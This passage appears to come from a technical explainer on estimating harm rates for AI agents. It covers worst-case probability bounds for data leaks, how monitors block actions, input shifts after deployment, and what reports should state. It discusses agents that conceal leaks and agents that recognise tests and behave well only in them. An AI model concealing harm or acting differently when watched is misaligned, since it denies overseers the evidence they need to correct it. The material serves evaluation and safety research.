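When the data don't determine how two events depend on each other, the auditor can calculate a range of probabilities that covers every possible dependence. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that handle sensitive files. In its example, an agent redacts file a, combines it with file b and sends the result to an outsider. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if b is sensitive, or if a is sensitive and the redaction fails.

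If the three events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. If redaction fails only on sensitive files, and only when b is harmless, the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%, the highest value consistent with the three inputs. The lowest is 20%, when redaction fails only on files that are not sensitive. A monitor that blocks files at a leak probability of 30% or more would release this file if it assumed independence, but block it if it used the worst case.

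Finding the worst case exactly means optimising over every joint distribution, which requires a variable for each of the 2^n combinations of n facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace this with a smaller problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs. Its answer can be too high but never too low, and on two sets of agent runs it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. At a risk limit of 20%, it blocked every action it should have in both sets and no others. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of those actions in one set. The experiments used randomly generated input probabilities and had no record of actual leaks, so these scores measure only agreement with the exact worst case.

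The same reasoning shows the weak point in the document-reading agent's chain. Untrusted content and a leak occur together in 0.206% of runs, and the agent conceals a leak in 0.351%. Untrusted content can therefore be present in at most 0.206 / 0.351 = 59% of concealed leaks. It could also be present in none, because leaks without untrusted content outnumber concealed leaks. Based on these figures alone, the share could be anything from 0% to 59%, so the chain's 17.5% comes almost entirely from its independence assumption.

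These bounds widen as a run gets longer. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 64% if the files are independent and 100% in the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can drift towards 1 on long runs. Knowing that sensitive files tend to occur together, for instance, can narrow the bound. Assuming independence can then overstate the risk. In a version of their test where all the input files were positively correlated, the simulation assumed independence, and 39% of the actions it blocked at the 20% limit were acceptable.

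### When deployment differs from the test

Every estimate so far applies to the inputs and conditions of the test. Suppose that after release the share of runs with untrusted content rises from 10% to 30%. The auditor can change that share in the surrogate and recompute the rate of concealed leaks. The chain predicts that the rate will rise from 0.35% to 0.41%, but it will rise to 0.68%. The missing link didn't distort the estimate of the overall rate during testing because the two errors in the concealment rate cancelled out, but they no longer cancel when the mix of inputs changes.

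If only the inputs change, and no input becomes more than r times as common as it was in the test, any harm rate can rise by at most a factor of r. Here r is 3, and the true rate roughly doubles. This limit does not cover inputs that never occurred in the test.

Changes within a category can be just as important, and a coarse surrogate will miss them. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A surrogate with a single variable for "harmful request" would treat both versions as the same input. Eshra and colleagues found differences of up to two orders of magnitude when they changed how they generated prompts. Jones and colleagues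 drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't cover such changes.

Replaying real conversations is one way to bring the test closer to deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use. According to AlgeriaTech, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but errors were roughly a factor of ten in edge cases. The estimate for a particular behaviour can therefore still be far off even when the median error is small.

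Systems may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations partly because, they say, most pre-release evaluations are generally recognisable as tests. Skapars and Manino give the same warning about their generated scenarios, and suggest starting from real user messages and running longer conversations.

If the log records whether the agent suspects it is being tested, a surrogate can partly correct for the effect of that suspicion. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 60% of test runs, and does harm in 0.1% of the runs where it suspects a test and 1% of the runs where it doesn't. The overall rate of harm in testing is 0.46%. If the agent suspects a test in only 5% of real runs, the rate after release will be 0.96%. The auditor can calculate this by changing one table in the surrogate. The correction works only if the labels capture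 suspicion that the agent doesn't voice, and if suspicion itself, rather than something correlated with it, changes the behaviour.

An agent that always recognises a test and behaves well in it produces the same log as a safe agent, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart. It passes every held-out check, and three million clean runs put an upper limit of one in a million on its failure rate in tests, but not in deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest designing an input distribution broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything that could occur in deployment, and then estimating the chance of catastrophe under it. That would require reliable estimates of extremely small probabilities for large models, which none of these methods has yet been shown to provide.

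### What to report beside each number

An exact answer looks equally precise whether thousands of cases support it or none, so the report has to supply the context. The table below gives it for one query about the document-reading agent, assuming a log of 10,000 runs whose rates match the true rates.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and condition | Untrusted content was present, given that the agent concealed a leak |
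| System and inputs | Model version, tools, instructions and effort setting; untrusted content in 10% of runs |
| Surrogate's answer and graph | 53%, from a network of width 2 with a link from untrusted content to concealment |
| Direct count | 19 of 35 concealed leaks, or 54% (95% interval 38% to 70%) |
| Other graphs tried | 17.5% from the chain, which failed the held-out test |
| Range without the independence assumption | 0% to 59% |
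| Type of calculation | Exact under the surrogate; no correction by importance sampling |
| Label quality | Share of labels that a person checked, with the errors found in each direction |
| Signs of test recognition | Number of runs in which the agent voiced suspicion, and the answer without them |
| Sensitivity to inputs | 81% if untrusted content rises to 30% of runs |

If the log contains no case of the harm, the direct count gives only an upper limit of about 3/n, and the report should label the surrogate's figure as an extrapolation. If most of that figure comes from smoothing, the report should give only the upper limit. The direct interval and the spread between plausible graphs should determine how many decimal places to report. Here the log supports only "about half", although the software will print 0.5288.
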